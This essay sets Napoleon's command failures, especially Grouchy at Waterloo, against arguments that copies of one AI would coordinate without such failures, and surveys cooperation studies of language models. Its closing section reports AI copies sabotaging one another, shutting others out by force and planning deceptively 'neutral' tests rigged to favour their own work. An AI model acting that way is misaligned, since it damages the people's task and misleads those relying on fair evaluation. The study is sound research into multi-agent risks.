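# Whether an AI that delegates to copies of itself avoids the failures of Napoleon's detached marshals

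## How Napoleon's detached marshals failed

Napoleon Bonaparte, emperor of France from 1804 to 1814 and again for about a hundred days in 1815, led armies too large for one man to direct by eye. He split them into corps of roughly ten to thirty thousand men, each with its own infantry, cavalry and guns, and each able to march and fight alone for a day or so. He put senior generals and marshals, who held the highest rank in the French army, in command of the corps. A commander was detached when he worked out of Napoleon's sight and beyond quick reach of a rider. He could not ask what his orders meant, or report that things had changed, and get an answer in time to use it.

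The system won Napoleon many victories. At Auerstedt in 1806, Marshal Davout beat a Prussian army about twice the size of his single corps. But Napoleon also lost battles and whole bodies of troops when subordinates misread orders, acted on old news, quarrelled or changed sides. Historians have argued longest over Marshal Emmanuel de Grouchy, who spent the day of Waterloo following the Prussian army while most of it marched away from him to help defeat Napoleon.

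### Grouchy's two days

In June 1815 Napoleon invaded Belgium to beat the Duke of Wellington's army of British, Dutch, Belgian and German troops and Marshal Blücher's Prussians before the two could combine. On 16 June he defeated Blücher at Ligny while Marshal Ney fought Wellington at Quatre Bras, six miles away. He did not destroy the Prussians, partly because one of his corps went astray. About 21,000 men under General d'Erlon spent the afternoon marching from Ney's battle towards Napoleon's and back, and fought in neither. The American military historian John Codman Ropes, in *The Campaign of Waterloo* (third edition, 1893), thinks the sight of this unidentified column made Napoleon delay his final attack for two hours, which left him too little daylight for a pursuit. Historians still disagree about who sent d'Erlon. Paul O'Keeffe writes in *Waterloo: The Aftermath* that Napoleon ordered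 the corps away directly, bypassing Ney. Ropes thinks that Napoleon wrote only to Ney, and that a staff officer later misremembered whom the order was for.

The Prussians retreated north to Wavre during the night, which kept them within a day's march of Wellington. Next morning nobody on the French side knew where they had gone, and the obvious guess was east, along their supply line to Namur and Liège. *The Battle of Wavre and Grouchy's Retreat* (1905), by the British engineer officer W. Hyde Kelly, follows the French search almost hour by hour. At 4 a.m. General Pajol's cavalry set off down the Namur road and captured a stray Prussian battery, which strengthened the belief that the whole army had gone that way. By 9.30 General Exelmans had found some 20,000 Prussians resting at Gembloux, north-east of Ligny. He did not harass them or send word to Grouchy at once, and he never told Pajol,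 who kept searching the wrong area. Meanwhile, Napoleon toured the battlefield and talked politics with his generals until about eleven.

Napoleon then ordered Grouchy to pursue the Prussians. Grouchy was a cavalryman who had been a marshal for two months and had never held an independent command. Napoleon gave him two infantry corps, an extra division and two cavalry corps, which totalled 33,000 men by Ropes's count and 33,600 by Kelly's, more than a quarter of the army that had entered Belgium. Grouchy objected that the Prussians had a twelve-hour start and that following them would take him further from the main army, and he asked to go with Napoleon instead. Napoleon repeated the order, and dictated a written version to General Bertrand because Marshal Soult, his chief of staff, was elsewhere.

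In it he told Grouchy to gather his force at Gembloux, scout towards Namur and Maastricht, pursue the enemy and keep the two infantry corps within a league of each other. He also told him to find out whether the Prussians were separating from the English or meant to join them for another battle in front of Brussels. So Napoleon raised the possibility of the Prussian move that ruined him a day before it happened, but he didn't tell Grouchy what to do if it did.

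These are the messages that then passed between the two men.

| Sent | Message | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June, 11.30 a.m. by Kelly's account, nearer 1 p.m. by Ropes's | Napoleon to Grouchy: go to Gembloux, pursue, find out what the Prussians intend | Same day |
| 17 June, 10 p.m. | Grouchy to Napoleon: the Prussians seem to have split, one column for Wavre and one eastwards; part may be joining Wellington | Before 10 a.m. on the 18th |
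| 18 June, 2 or 3 a.m. | Grouchy to Napoleon: he will march on Sart-à-Walhain, a village on the way to Wavre | Before 1 p.m. |
| 18 June, 6 a.m. | Grouchy to Napoleon: Blücher is making for Brussels by way of Wavre, perhaps to fight beside Wellington | Unknown |
| 18 June, 10 a.m. | Soult, for Napoleon, to Grouchy: we are about to attack at Waterloo; move on Wavre, so as to come nearer to us | About 4 p.m. |
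| 18 June, 11 a.m. | Grouchy to Napoleon: he will be at Wavre by evening and asks for further instructions | After the battle had begun |
| 18 June, 1 p.m. | Soult, for Napoleon, to Grouchy: join our right; Prussians are in sight | 5 p.m. by O'Keeffe's account, between 6 and 7 by Ropes's |

Some of this is less certain than a table makes it look. Project Hougoumont, a body set up to save a farm on the battlefield, treats the 1 p.m. order as Napoleon's answer to the 6 a.m. report, and says it is unclear when that report arrived. Yet Soult's opening line in the order refers to a letter written at two in the morning. Grouchy also disputed the first order. In pamphlets from 1818 onwards he denied having received any written order on the 17th, citing Soult's order book, which had come into his hands after the battle. But Napoleon had dictated the first order to Bertrand, so it was unlikely to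 be in Soult's book. Its text was published in 1842, in an admiring biography of Grouchy.

Grouchy's infantry ended the 17th less than seven miles from Ligny. It had rained hard, the roads were awful, and he stopped at Gembloux with two hours of daylight left. By 10 p.m. Exelmans had fairly good evidence that the Prussians were heading for Wavre, and at about 2.30 a.m. local peasants reported that three Prussian corps had gone that way. Grouchy ordered the march to start at 6 a.m., but General Vandamme's corps did not leave until nearly eight because its breakfast was not ready.

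Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*, spent that day at Wavre as chief of staff to the corps that Grouchy eventually attacked. He later used the word "friction" for the small delays, errors and accidents that make simple plans hard to carry out in war. Friction does not fully explain Grouchy's failure, because the Prussians had it too. General Bülow's corps, which led their march to Waterloo, lost two hours to a fire in the main street of Wavre, and its rear did not reach the heights near Napoleon's flank until 3 p.m. But Blücher had ordered Bülow to keep his men hidden if Wellington was not yet seriously engaged, and otherwise to attack the French right flank with all his strength, so Bülow would know what to do even if he arrived late.

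Late that morning Grouchy stopped at a house in Walhain, where Gérard, who commanded one of his two infantry corps, found him eating strawberries. From the garden they heard heavy guns to the west. Gérard urged him to march towards them, but Grouchy refused. He understood his orders to be to pursue the Prussians and never lose sight of them. Exelmans had just reported contact with their rearguard ahead, and sending part of the force across the river Dyle, which lay between Grouchy and Napoleon, would split it at a dangerous moment. The two men later disagreed about the time. Gérard said they heard the guns at about eleven, while Grouchy's first account said he heard them between one and two, in a wood further on.

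The report Grouchy had sent at eleven explains much about his refusal to march toward the gunfire. He wrote that by evening he would be between the Prussians and Wellington, whom he presumed to be retreating from Napoleon, and that new orders would reach him in time for his move the next day. If Wellington was retreating, the gunfire came from a rearguard action and Grouchy had no need to hurry.

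Soult's 10 a.m. order reached Grouchy at about 4 p.m. It named Wavre but also told him to come nearer to the main army. Grouchy was already heading for Wavre and took the order as approval. Ropes dismisses this reading. He compares Grouchy to a servant whose master, on a walking tour, tells him to take the baggage to a certain town so as to have it within reach. The servant finds the road between the town and his master cut, but takes the baggage to the town anyway. The comparison is fair to Soult's wording, but Grouchy could not see the road between Wavre and Napoleon. The order was also six hours old. Prussian cavalry held the country between the two French forces, and Kelly notes that messengers had to make very wide detours.

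In his last order to Grouchy, Soult wrote that the battle was at that moment *engagée* ("under way") on the line of Waterloo. Grouchy maintained to the end of his life that he had read *gagnée* ("won"). He blamed the handwriting and said his chief of staff and senior aide had read it the same way. The chief of staff added that Grouchy had questioned the officer who brought the letter, but the man was too drunk to answer. The letter's postscript casts doubt on Grouchy's reading, because in it Soult warned that Bülow was about to attack the French flank and told Grouchy to come at once and crush him, which would be an odd request if the battle were already won. The word probably made no difference, since, as O'Keeffe points out, by five o'clock Grouchy had more than 30,000 men and nearly a hundred guns on the wrong side of six miles of wooded, broken country.

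Napoleon was as wrong about the Prussians as Grouchy was, and for longer. At breakfast on the 18th his brother Jérôme passed on gossip from an inn that the Prussians would march from Wavre to join Wellington. Napoleon replied that they would need at least two days after a battle like Ligny, and that Grouchy would deal with them. Later that day a cavalry colonel, Marbot, reported a strong column approaching from the east. By Marbot's account, Napoleon answered that it could only be Grouchy, driving some stray Prussians before him. The column was in fact Bülow's Prussian corps. Napoleon still sent Marbot to find the head of Grouchy's column at the bridges of the upper Dyle, where Grouchy had never been.

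### The Elster bridge

Twenty months earlier, on 19 October 1813, Napoleon was retreating from Leipzig after three days of fighting against the armies of Russia, Austria, Prussia and Sweden. His troops were leaving westwards along a causeway that crossed the river Elster on one stone bridge. He ordered engineers to mine the bridge so that they could destroy it once the last French troops had crossed. General Dulauloy was responsible for the task and gave it to Colonel Montfort of the engineers. Montfort then left the bridge, by the usual account to find out which corps would cross last. He put a corporal and a few sappers in charge of the explosives and told them to light the fuse when the enemy appeared.

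At about one in the afternoon, the corporal lit the fuse after seeing Russian skirmishers or hearing firing nearby (accounts differ). French soldiers were packed on the bridge, and the rearguard was still fighting in the town. Marshal Macdonald swam across the river, but Marshal Poniatowski, promoted three days before, drowned. Napoleon's bulletin put the loss at about 12,000 men; other estimates of those the explosion cut off go as high as 30,000.

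The order to blow up the bridge had passed through three people. Napoleon wanted to stop a pursuit once his army had crossed, but by the time the order reached the corporal, it was only to blow up the bridge when the enemy came into sight, and he more or less did that. In the bulletin, Napoleon blamed Montfort for leaving his post and the corporal for misunderstanding his job. Later critics have blamed Napoleon and his staff at least as much, because they gave an army of that size only one solid bridge to leave by.

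### Rivals and a defector

Napoleon's marshals fought in Spain and Portugal from 1808, mostly without him, and often would not help one another. In March 1811, during the retreat from Portugal, Ney refused an order from his superior, Marshal Masséna, who dismissed him. Two months later, at Fuentes de Oñoro, Masséna wanted the Imperial Guard cavalry to charge, but according to Marbot's memoirs its commander refused to move without word from his own chief, Marshal Bessières. In 1812 Soult, comfortable in Andalusia, resisted demands from Joseph Bonaparte, king of Spain and nominally his commander, to send troops to the hard-pressed armies further north.

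Marshal Marmont went further, and had been in touch with the Austrian commander, Schwarzenberg, before his corps marched into the allied lines on the night of 4 to 5 April 1814. Paris had fallen on 31 March, and Napoleon was at Fontainebleau trying to save the throne for his infant son, with his remaining army as his only bargaining counter. Marmont's corps, some 11,000 men, was the nearest to the enemy. Most of its soldiers did not know where they were marching, and Marmont later maintained that his generals had moved without his permission. Tsar Alexander of Russia now had no reason to bargain, and Napoleon abdicated unconditionally on 6 April.

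### Causes and blame

| Cause | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| Aims: the subordinate wants something else | Marmont in 1814; the marshals in Spain |
| Judgement: he weighs what he knows badly | Grouchy keeps to the Wavre road after hearing the guns |
| Understanding of the order | "Wavre" against "nearer to us"; *engagée* read as *gagnée* |
| Local information: someone knows and the others do not | Exelmans watches the Prussians at Gembloux while Pajol hunts for them near Namur |
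| Delay | The 10 a.m. order arrives at about 4 p.m. |
| Loss of the order's purpose on its way down | The corporal at the Elster bridge |
| An error shared with the commander | Napoleon and Grouchy both discount a Prussian march to Waterloo |

Grouchy appears in most of these rows, and historians disagree about which failures to blame him for. Ropes complains that many writers assume that the more they blame Napoleon, the less they can blame Grouchy, and the reverse. He blames both. He argues that Napoleon should never have sent Grouchy off with 33,000 men once he suspected that the Prussians might join Wellington. Napoleon then failed to tell Grouchy on the night of the 17th that he had found Wellington drawn up for battle, and he did not pass on a cavalry report of a third Prussian column heading for Wavre until mid-morning. He also never explicitly told Grouchy to cross the Dyle if the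 Prussians were there. On this account, some of the trouble lay in what Grouchy had been told rather than in his judgement.

Ropes still blames Grouchy. Grouchy knew by daybreak on the 18th that the Prussians had gone to Wavre, and Ropes thinks that if he had then made for the bridge at Moustier, he could have crossed before eleven and caught Bülow's corps strung out on bad roads. Grouchy was outnumbered and would have lost that fight, but Napoleon would probably have had only Wellington to face. Kelly agrees about the bridge but allows that the mud counts heavily in Grouchy's favour. The French historian Charras also thought that Grouchy should have marched for Moustier at dawn, but expected him to find 40,000 Prussians and 150 guns waiting behind the river. General Hamley, a British writer on strategy, approved of the march on Wavre, since Grouchy did not know that Wellington would stand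 and fight. The disagreement is mostly over how quickly the Prussians would have noticed Grouchy, and nobody can settle that now. Gérard's advice is even harder to assess because it came hours later, and Charras placed two Prussian divisions in the woods that Grouchy would have had to pass, though Ropes doubts that they were so far forward. The preface to *The Campaign of 1815* concedes that the dealings between Napoleon and Grouchy over the two days have not been fully explained.

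In exile on St Helena, Napoleon wrote that at ten on the night of the 17th he had sent Grouchy word of the coming battle, with an order to detach part of his force towards the main army before daybreak. Ropes thinks no such order existed, but he does not think Napoleon was lying. He had found the same kind of error in Napoleon's account of Ney at Quatre Bras. Napoleon remembered ordering a column of 8,000 infantry with 28 guns to a particular village, but the surviving orders only tell Ney to beat the enemy in front of him and then fall on the Prussian flank. Ropes's explanation is that Napoleon sent general instructions, worked out in his own head what a sensible man would do on receiving them, and years later remembered those actions as part of his written orders.

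## The claim that copies of one AI would do better

Napoleon could not count on his marshals to do what he would have done in their place. Several writers on AI have argued that an AI commander would not have this problem, because it could put a copy of itself in every post.

### What a copy is

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and calculates what text should come next. It does this using numbers called weights, which developers set during training and normally leave unchanged afterwards. The text it takes in is called its context, and includes its instructions, whatever it has read since, and everything it has done so far in the session. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once.

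A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. A company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once. The copies share the knowledge, skills and habits they got from training, but each has its own context. If one copy opens a file, the others have no information about it until someone adds the file, or a summary of it, to their contexts. Even two copies with identical contexts can answer differently, because the software usually picks each next word partly by chance.

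In many systems, a lead copy divides the work and writes instructions for the other copies. Each copy's context begins with those instructions, which may be nearly all it knows about the job. When a copy finishes, it writes a report that goes into the lead copy's context. The lead copy doesn't learn what the report leaves out unless it checks for itself.

In one looser arrangement, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had groups of agents build a text-based fantasy game over twelve hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups had instructions simply to form teams and work together, while others had set roles. Either way, a copy working on its own piece is in something like Grouchy's position, with its orders and whatever it can find out for itself.

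### Patel's company

The boldest version of the claim comes from Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines future models that are artificial general intelligences (AGIs), able to do basically anything a person can do, and asks what a company would be like if every worker and manager were one of them.

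Such a company could copy its best engineers as often as it liked, along with their judgement and unwritten know-how. But Patel expects copying to change management even more. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies could set the strategy for every product, review every code change, answer every customer and handle every negotiation.

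A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for another person has interests of his own and that person can't fully check on him. Patel thinks this problem would vanish inside the company. He expects every employee to work only for the company's profit and to have the judgement to see what matters. His claim therefore covers both Marmont's self-interest and Grouchy's poor judgement.

A human chief executive learns about his company from filtered reports. Patel's central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would instead keep sending out copies and reabsorbing what they had learned. He suggests it could do this through written summaries, direct changes to the weights, or the sharing of latent representations, which are the internal numbers a model computes between input and output. A copy that received another's internal numbers would not have to work out from words what the other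 meant. Patel therefore concludes that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

The conclusion holds only if the more exotic methods work. A written summary is like one of Grouchy's reports, in that its writer decides what to leave out. Patel wonders in a footnote whether copies should still exchange something like words, since a narrow channel forces the sender to compress what it knows into an insight. That may well be good advice, but a copy that followed it would be deliberately leaving out some of what it knows.

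His company also wouldn't consist entirely of exact copies. He expects it to use many "distilled" versions of the central AI, which are usually smaller models trained from a larger one, each with deep knowledge of one job, such as running a data centre. These would have different weights from the central AI and from one another. The more a company specialises its workers this way, the less it can count on them being the same.

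Patel also thinks a company that grows too large could lose touch with what customers want, because its internal planning would no longer be tested by profit and loss. He expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between the AI staff, who would know everything about the company, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing. At the top of the essay he calls it "shooting-the-shit" and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. Anyone who quotes his line about miscommunication ought to include that figure.

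### Earlier versions

Others had similar ideas before Patel and reached them in different ways. Most were thinking about whole brain emulations, also called uploads or ems, which are programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An emulation remembers what happens to it, so copies of one emulation start out identical and become less alike as their experiences differ.

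Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, based his argument on loyalty. He described a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each willing to be deleted for the sake of the group's shared aims. An employer could save an emulation at its freshest, run a copy for an hour's job, then delete it and start another for the next job. Most people would object to being that copy, but a member of a superorganism would not. Shulman thought this willingness would make superorganisms productive enough to dominate an unregulated market.

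The same technique gives the employer workers it can trust. The employer could put copies of a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software, and then use only the saved version that passed. With this technology, Napoleon could have offered a copy of Marmont a fake deal with Schwarzenberg and watched what he did. Because experience might change a copy's values, Shulman proposed replacing each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work. He imagined billions of such copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all held the same ideology. In a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

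Patel wants the company to keep everything its copies learn, but Shulman's safeguard against disloyalty depends on discarding much of it. Shulman does allow for saving a new version once a copy has learned what a task requires, but the employer would then have to test that version too.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argued that people misunderstand one another because they attach slightly different concepts to the same words. Copies would have very similar concepts, so they would misunderstand one another less. He also suggested that a digital mind could simulate how various readers might take a message, then add caveats to rule out the wrong readings. Such a check might have made Soult's order about Wavre clearer.

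The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups of self-interested people struggle to obtain things that benefit everyone, since each can leave the effort to the rest. Starting from this argument, Sotala suggested that designers might build minds without self-interest, especially if many copies existed and losing one did little harm. But he doubted that copying alone was enough, since uploaded human minds might co-operate no better than people do now.

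In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also listed shared goals among the advantages of copies. His chapter on an economy of digital minds is more about cost. According to a reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 18*, he thought emulations would be so cheap to copy that it would often be convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, which would in a sense kill a person.

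The economist Robin Hanson has developed the idea of emulations further than others have, but he claims less for it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects them to trust their clan more than people trust their families or identical twins. But he doesn't expect a single clan to run a company. He expects work teams to combine varied information sources and thinking styles, and thinks firms would need strong rules against clan nepotism, which he expects to be worse than family nepotism. Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that start in the morning and end or retire by the close of the day. Spurs cost much less than long-lived workers but lose the chance to learn from the job.

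Hanson also answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that copies of one well-trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree on values, but denied that much follows from this, because "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions may also develop different values, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources. When copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that keeps every adaptation, and the copy that performs best on average across the tasks may be much worse at each one than the copy that specialises in it.

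Dai's argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) doesn't depend on emulations. He argued that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were copies of an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all of that cost would disappear. The company wouldn't need to monitor its staff, and they would have no reason to scheme against one another or put on costly displays of loyalty. He saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy, and he thought some governments might try it.

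Dai and Hanson disagree about where coordination costs come from. Dai explicitly lists only costs that arise because people value different things, and he takes these to be nearly all the coordination costs inside a company. Hanson thinks many other things matter. Napoleon's cases favour Hanson, since only Marmont's failure and the feuds in Spain clearly came from differing aims. But Dai was writing about companies, where bosses may well spend more time on office politics than on lost messages.

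### Five claims in one

These writers tend to run together five claims, any of which could be true without the others.

| Claim | The argument for it | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Copies have the same aims | Shulman would test one version and reuse it; Dai would have every worker serve one person | Marmont's defection; the marshals' refusals to help one another in Spain |
| Copies have the same skill | Patel would put the best available mind in every post | The choice of Grouchy for an independent command |
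| Copies read an order the same way | Sotala expects them to share concepts | The argument over "Wavre" and "nearer to us" |
| Copies exchange knowledge cheaply | Patel would have them share internal numbers instead of words | Pajol's search near Namur while Exelmans watched the Prussians at Gembloux; the corporal's ignorance of what the Elster order was for |
| Copies can merge what they have learned | Patel would have the central AI reabsorb it | Napoleon's belief that Grouchy was at the upper Dyle |

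Some of these claims are better supported than others. Identical weights give copies the same skill at once and probably give them mostly the same aims. They do less to make copies read an order the same way. When Soult wrote "Wavre" and Grouchy read it, they had different ideas of what Wellington was doing, and two copies of one officer could have differed in the same way. Copies can exchange knowledge only if they have a working connection, enough room in the context window, and a sender who realises that the news matters to another copy. Merging in Patel's full sense depends on methods that researchers are still testing.

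The table leaves out two causes of trouble in Napoleon's campaigns. One is delay, since a copy that has lost contact with the lead copy has to act on its last instructions, as Grouchy did. The other is a mistake that commander and subordinate share. A copy of Napoleon commanding Grouchy's force might have handled it better, but it would probably have set out with Napoleon's mistaken beliefs about the Prussians, so the sameness that helps elsewhere could do harm here.

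### The reply

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to co-operate. Collusion occurs when agents co-operate although they should compete, as when sellers fix prices. Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to co-operate despite having the same goal.

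Hammond and colleagues say agents share a goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes. Two people competing for the same prize don't qualify, but two team-mates who win or lose it together do, provided neither minds who scores. Hammond and colleagues think people rarely meet this standard, while developers can give several AI agents exactly the same goal. They expect the most common case to be one person or company that sets several agents to work on one task, which describes a lead copy and its helpers fairly well. They therefore accept most of the claim about shared aims, but they still list ways that agents with the same goal can fail.

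One risk is that agents may choose plans that are each sensible but don't fit together. Driving on the left is safe if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right. To show this, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described pictures of road scenes to both. The two drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Without the special training, the same model failed in 2 of 40.

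This is weak evidence against copies. The extra training gave the two drivers different weights, so they were no longer copies, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025. If anything, the 2 failures in 40 favour Patel, because drivers with the same training mostly moved the same way. The result gives more reason to worry about his specialised workers, who would also have separate training.

Agents may also have too little time or contact to agree on anything, which matters most for split-second decisions. When several agents learn from the result of joint work, it can be hard to tell whose action made it succeed or fail.

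Hammond and colleagues expect simple forms of miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, and they note that systems built from the same base model may find one another easier to predict. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because none has a reason to lie or deviate. Hammond and colleagues worry more about cases where the task is too complex to explain fully, or where delay or privacy limits communication. Agents also have to notice that they need to coordinate, which is harder in an unfamiliar situation. Exelmans, for example, could have sent a rider to Pajol at any time that morning but didn't.

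The report treats unequal information as a separate cause of miscoordination and lists similar agents failing together among the risks of large networks. It supports Hanson's position more than Dai's. Shared goals remove a large class of problems, and the rest depend on what each agent knows and when.

Anyone about to hand a task to copies can therefore ask these questions, listed roughly in the order in which problems could arise.

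1. Do the copies want the same thing, even after each has received its own instructions and worked for a while on its own piece?
2. Will a copy read its instructions as the lead copy meant them, without the background that made them clear to the lead copy?
3. What will each copy see that the others won't, and will it realise that they need to know?
4. What will a copy do if the situation changes and no new instructions come? Blücher told Bülow what to do in either case, while Napoleon left Grouchy to guess.
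5. How much of the plan fits in a copy's context window, and how much gets through when that copy has to brief others?
6. If one copy makes a mistake, is there any reason to think another copy would catch it?
7. After all the briefing, reporting and checking, does the team get more done than one copy would alone, and at what cost?

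## Do the copies want the same thing?

Marmont took his corps over to the enemy, and the marshals in Spain left one another in trouble, because they wanted things that Napoleon did not. Dai and Shulman expect copies to cure this, since all of them come out of the same training. (To say that a model wants something means here only that it keeps working towards it, whatever does or doesn't go on inside.)

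But a copy gets its aims from both its weights and its instructions. The weights give every copy the same general tendencies, such as how hard it pushes to finish a job and how readily it gives way to others. The instructions set its current task, and in most teams they differ from copy to copy, because there is little point in giving ten copies the same task.

Even identical instructions can set copies against one another. "I want Andalusia held" and "I want to be the one who holds Andalusia" sound alike when one man says them. Two copies of Soult would have helped each other if both had simply wanted the province held, but they would have fought over it if each had wanted to be the one holding it. Their wishes would have been the same word for word, but "I" is what philosophers call an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who is speaking.

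Copies of an AI can put their own assignments ahead of the shared goal even if none of them is ambitious. Suppose a lead copy gives two others half a program each to write and tells both to make their half as good as possible. One of them has an hour left. It could polish its own half, which would improve the program slightly, or fix a serious fault in the other half. It will fix the fault if it wants the whole program to work, but it will polish its own half if it follows its instructions to the letter.

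Training can make copies rivals. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects that training agents in groups and rewarding each one for its share of the result would encourage free-riding, false claims of credit, and hiding work so that others can't take it. Every copy of an agent trained this way would then have the same habits.

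### Why exact copies might co-operate anyway

According to one argument, exact copies would co-operate even if each cared only about itself. The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without talking, whether to co-operate or defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used these payoffs.

| | The other co-operates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
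| You co-operate | $3 each | You get nothing, the other gets $5 |
| You defect | You get $5, the other gets nothing | $1 each |

Whatever the other player does, you get more by defecting. So two players who reason this way both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3.

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) thought the argument for defecting was wrong to treat the two choices as unconnected. A schoolgirl who correctly divides 507 by 13 knows that a schoolboy in another state who also does it correctly will get the same answer, though neither influences the other. Likewise, he argued, if the dilemma has a rational answer, all rational players will reach it. They will therefore either all co-operate or all defect, and everyone does better if they all co-operate. He called people who reason this way, and who know that the others do too, superrational. Fourny (2017) describes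 them as considering only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice.

Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends by mail. Each sent him one choice, to co-operate or defect, which he played against the choices of the other nineteen. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had co-operated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who co-operated got $15 each. Sidney Nagel, who defected, lost sleep over his choice but couldn't see how it would affect anyone else's.

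Hofstadter's friends were only roughly alike, so they could reasonably doubt that the others would think as they did. Two copies of a model with the same context run the same calculation, apart from the randomness in picking each word, so the argument fits them much better than it fits people.

Whether you should co-operate with a partner because he thinks as you do is still controversial. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you also to take the thousand dollars beside it. Lewis pointed out that a partner who thinks as you do works as a predictor of you. But he thought you should take the thousand as well, and that a prisoner should defect even if he was certain that his partner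 would decide as he did, because his own choice doesn't cause his partner's. Hofstadter would co-operate even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on the table.

Suppose Hofstadter is right that a copy should treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. Whether it should co-operate then depends on how alike the copies are. Let *q* be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever that is. Co-operating earns 3*q* dollars on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*, so co-operating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. For two copies that have just started with the same instructions, *q* could be well above that. After a day on different jobs, one may have read about a deadline or a quarrel that the other doesn't know about, and neither can see the other's context to check how far apart they have drifted.

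Members of larger teams need to be even more alike. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. If the others choose independently, holding back earns more on average as long as each of them has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. With 1,200 players the limit is about 0.2%. Copies with the same context probably wouldn't choose independently, which helps them, but small differences between their contexts do more harm as the team grows.

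Actual models have not behaved much like superrational players. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a twenty-round game. In each round, players receive ten points and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. With four players, a player gets back only 0.4 of each point it puts in, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if everyone gives all ten points, everyone ends the round with sixteen.

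In two studies, researchers paired different models and falsely told each that it was playing against itself. A superrational model should then have given everything. In the version with the larger effects, being told this made three of the four models give less when instructed to put the common good first and more when instructed to be selfish. Rewording the instructions changed some of these results.

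They then ran games among four real copies of one model. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to serve the group increased their giving by up to about 2.5 points when they knew that the others were copies. Selfish copies of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also increased theirs by up to 2.5 points. Selfish copies of Meta's Llama 4 gave less, and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed no reliable change. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Knowing that the others were copies made some difference, but not a consistent one. The models were from 2025 and played for points that didn't matter, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned that they were playing against themselves.

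More reasoning doesn't seem to help. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering often became free-riders in a similar game, while ordinary models mostly co-operated. When Anthropic had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2026, they all chose to defect.

### Three copies with three orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes what copies do when their instructions conflict. Anthropic had already seen something similar in real use. In each run, the researchers started three copies of one Claude model on separate machines and told each to translate the same software, on a fourth machine, into a different programming language. No copy knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

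Only one of the three could succeed. With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work more and more aggressively while protecting their own. A copy that considered who else might be changing the software could have guessed that someone else had a different order. The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were the worst at this. Anthropic attributes much of their escalation to a failure to consider what the others were trying to do.

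The models differed most in how the conflicts ended. Anthropic counted a truce only if all three copies agreed to settle. About 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, ended in a truce. Most of the runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one copy shutting the others out, or were still going after four hours. In other runs, all but one of the copies gave up.

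The figure for Mythos 5 makes the copies look a little more cooperative than they were, because it describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, one copy won by force and then undid what it had done. Anthropic says its Mythos models often locked the others out before settling, and it doesn't think more capable models are automatically better at getting along. But the difference between 98% and a minority of runs is large, and it must come mostly from training, since the task was the same.

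In the truces, copies often apologised in writing, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies instead agreed to test the three versions of the software and keep the fastest. The copy working in the programming language Rust planned to propose tests that would look neutral but would probably favour Rust. The two losing copies conceded graciously, which meant abandoning the instructions they had received.

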